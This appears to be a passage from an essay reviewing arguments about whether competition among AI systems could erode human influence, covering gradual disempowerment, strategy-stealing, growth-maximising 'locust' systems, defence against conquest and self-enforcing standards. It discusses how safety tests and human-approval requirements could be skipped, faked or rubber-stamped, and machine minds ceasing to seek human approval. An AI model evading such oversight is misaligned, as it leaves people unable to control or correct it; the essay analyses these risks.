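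In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi examines whether this pattern will continue. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is again the main example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over land. Machine minds could change much faster than human societies because people or other machines could copy and modify them easily. Competition might favour those that enjoyed work more or feared failure more. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine minds might stop being conscious altogether if consciousness didn't help them compete.

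Many practices survive today despite being a competitive disadvantage, which seems to be evidence against the view that competition eliminates them. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. People currently have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes so quickly that a practice that helps in one period may be useless in the next. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection will have time to eliminate disadvantageous practices.

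Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that people don't want. Without one, separate powers might coordinate well enough to do the same. If they don't, defence might still be so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, that chance is 12.5 per cent. For it to be below 1 per cent with equal chances, each condition would need about a 79 per cent chance of holding.

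Assadi gives no estimates of his own and concludes only that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. That seems right, though the lower bound depends on competition always changing what people care about. If some goals are no disadvantage in competition, they could survive even if all three conditions failed.

A future shaped by competition among machines might not be a bad one. Beren Millidge points out in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that human values evolved under harsh competition for limited resources. Competition among machines might also produce values that people would recognise. But this would be little comfort to someone trying to preserve a particular institution, because the machines could develop friendship or curiosity without keeping any law or standard from the 2020s.

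### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies have a reason to look after people because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, that reason weakens.

Suppose ordinary people pay £80 of every £100 a government collects in tax. A policy that makes those people a tenth poorer costs the government about £8. If machines do the work and the companies that own them pay £95 of every £100, the same policy costs it 50p. The government can still choose to protect its citizens, but it no longer loses much tax revenue by neglecting them.

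Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and in culture, where AI could make more of the decisions and produce more of what people read and watch. Losing human influence in one area could speed up its loss in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers might use their profits to lobby for weaker protections, while AI-written media made the change seem normal. Each step could look reasonable to the people taking it, and the process might become effectively irreversible.

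This matters for the political route because a constitution depends on people who are willing and able to defend it. Its text could stay the same while citizens lost the ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital and receive a large income from it. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose economic power, but it is much less reassuring for the majority because, according to the reply, only a small fraction of people would own these assets. Owners could also ask loyal AI advisers to warn them before they gave up too much control. But if following such warnings slowed companies down, those whose owners ignored them would grow faster.

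Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, such as organised resistance. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may protest, form parties or demand bans long before the machines are ready. Jedlička therefore thinks that some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

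Resistance does make a smooth decline less likely, but its timing matters, because a strike can stop an office only while it depends on its staff. Competition also limits the choice in Roland's image, because the groups that walk through the door may outgrow those that stay behind. So the best chance to write protections into law is probably while employers and governments still need people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts the main argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, finds all the known options horrible.

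### Goals that cost nothing to keep

If a goal doesn't make its holders less competitive, selection does not act against it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers whether this could protect human goals in a world with powerful AI systems. The assumption is that people with AI systems of their own can use a strategy equivalent to any that an AI with other goals and similar resources uses to gain influence. They can decide later what to do with the influence. Under this assumption, if people who want a decentralised machine society start with 30 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 30 per cent of the influence.

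The name comes from game theory. In some games, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines a competition between someone who wants to create happiness and an AI that wants to make paperclips. Both build factories, save money and defend themselves. They behave differently only at the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips.

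Postponing goals until the competition is over protects only goals that can wait. Someone who wants decentralised security or human oversight usually wants it during the competition, because it is meant to affect how machines behave then. If it would slow growth by 1 percentage point a year, postponing it avoids that loss but means going without it until the competition ends. A group that postpones its goals also has to keep them unchanged while it acts like its rivals, and value drift could make it forget why it was competing.

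Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. Some groups won't lie or cause suffering to win. People also need food, air and protection that machines don't, so a group that cares about people has to spend resources on them. If this spending and its moral limits keep the group's growth rate 2 percentage points a year below its rivals', its share will fall from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent in a century. A rival could gain a further advantage by not worrying whether its successors share its values.

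Carlsmith's hardest case is a system that values growth for its own sake, which he calls a "locust". It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster. A system that values making paperclips could agree with its rivals to expand more slowly, because it needs those resources for paperclips. The locust has no reason to agree, since it values only rapid expansion.

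Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an arms race, in which every side would prefer to spend less. AI systems good at bargaining might end an arms race, but bargaining couldn't remove a real conflict of goals. Somebody would have to stop people from creating locusts or limit the locusts' growth, which could require a dangerous amount of central power. A questioner suggested that liberal democracies already use targeted limits on competition. Carlsmith largely agreed and said the right answer may be a rather boring mixture of control and freedom.

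No such creature exists today, and Carlsmith admits that the danger depends on the physics of space travel, in which he isn't an expert. But milder versions of the danger are easier to imagine. Owners who reinvest all their income will grow richer faster than owners who spend some of it on things they value, even if neither group wants growth for its own sake.

### Defence that costs less than attack

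An arrangement that slows growth could also survive if faster-growing rivals can't take it over. Assadi mentions the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who remained hunter-gatherers partly because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. Nuclear weapons can offer similar protection. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

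If a defender must spend 20p to resist each £1 that an attacker spends, a group with at least a sixth of all military resources could hold off everyone else combined. If defence costs as much as attack, the group would need half. The share held by the design with human approval would take about 161 years to fall from a half to a sixth. Cheaper defence would give it longer, but it would be permanently safe only if its share stopped falling before dropping below the minimum needed for defence.

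In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that settling space might keep the influence of early arrangements from falling. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever reaches them first could keep them indefinitely, and the first division of space would decide much of what happened afterwards. That division could come soon after advanced AI arrives. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in our galaxy and to other galaxies. If the first claims did last, the rules for claiming star systems would be among the most influential institutions anyone could design.

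History gives less reason for confidence that defence will keep its advantage. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found better weapons. Assadi points out that a way to block nuclear missiles could quickly remove the protection those missiles now give. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defence will have the advantage in space. That question remains open because there has been no war over a star system to learn from.

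Defence also protects against conquest and little else. A society could keep its borders and still lose its citizens to a richer neighbour, or copy the neighbour's institutions because they work better. Weapons won't help if its own machine minds become convinced that seeking human approval is a waste of time. A strong defence also preserves harmful arrangements just as effectively as good ones.

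### Standards that every competitor uses

A burden that falls equally on all competitors doesn't change their relative positions. For example, a safety rule that cut the growth of all machine minds by 1 percentage point a year would leave their shares unchanged. Keeping everyone under the rule would be difficult, because the first group to abandon it would start to outgrow the others.

Some standards largely solve this problem because a user who leaves loses contact with everyone else. Assadi mentions the Border Gateway Protocol, which separate networks use to route traffic across the internet. No central authority forces them to use it, but a network that stopped would cut itself off. Such a standard can survive intense competition among the companies that use it.

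A standard is less secure if enough users can leave together. Suppose each company earns 20 per cent of its income from exchanging work with others when it can reach the whole market, and proportionally less when it can reach only part of it. If the standard costs 1 per cent of income, a group of companies gains by leaving only if it has more than 95 per cent of the market. If the standard costs 10 per cent, a group with just over half of the market gains. Expensive protections are therefore much easier to lose than cheap ones, especially in a concentrated industry where two or three companies could agree to leave.

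Political rivalry could have the same effect. If American and Chinese machine minds did most of their business within separate blocs, each bloc could drop a shared rule without losing much trade.

It also matters whether competitors can see each other cheating. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to divide their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place and moved to the next one each day. They monitored the arrangement themselves, without any outside authority. A machine that uses the wrong message format is also easy to detect, because the connection fails. But a company that secretly skips a safety test may look exactly like one that runs it.

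Software that checks compliance can be rigged. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write a program for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked sound but would help one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts that this would be enough, because a neural network may be almost as hard to interpret as a brain.

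These differences can help people choose what to promote now. A decentralised way of proving identity has a good chance of surviving competition if it is cheap and every machine needs it to trade. A requirement for human approval is harder to preserve, because it costs more and a competitor can pretend to follow it. Designers could improve its chances by requiring proof of approval in the identity standard, so that other machines would refuse requests without it. Competitors might still satisfy the rule by paying people to approve every request without reading it.
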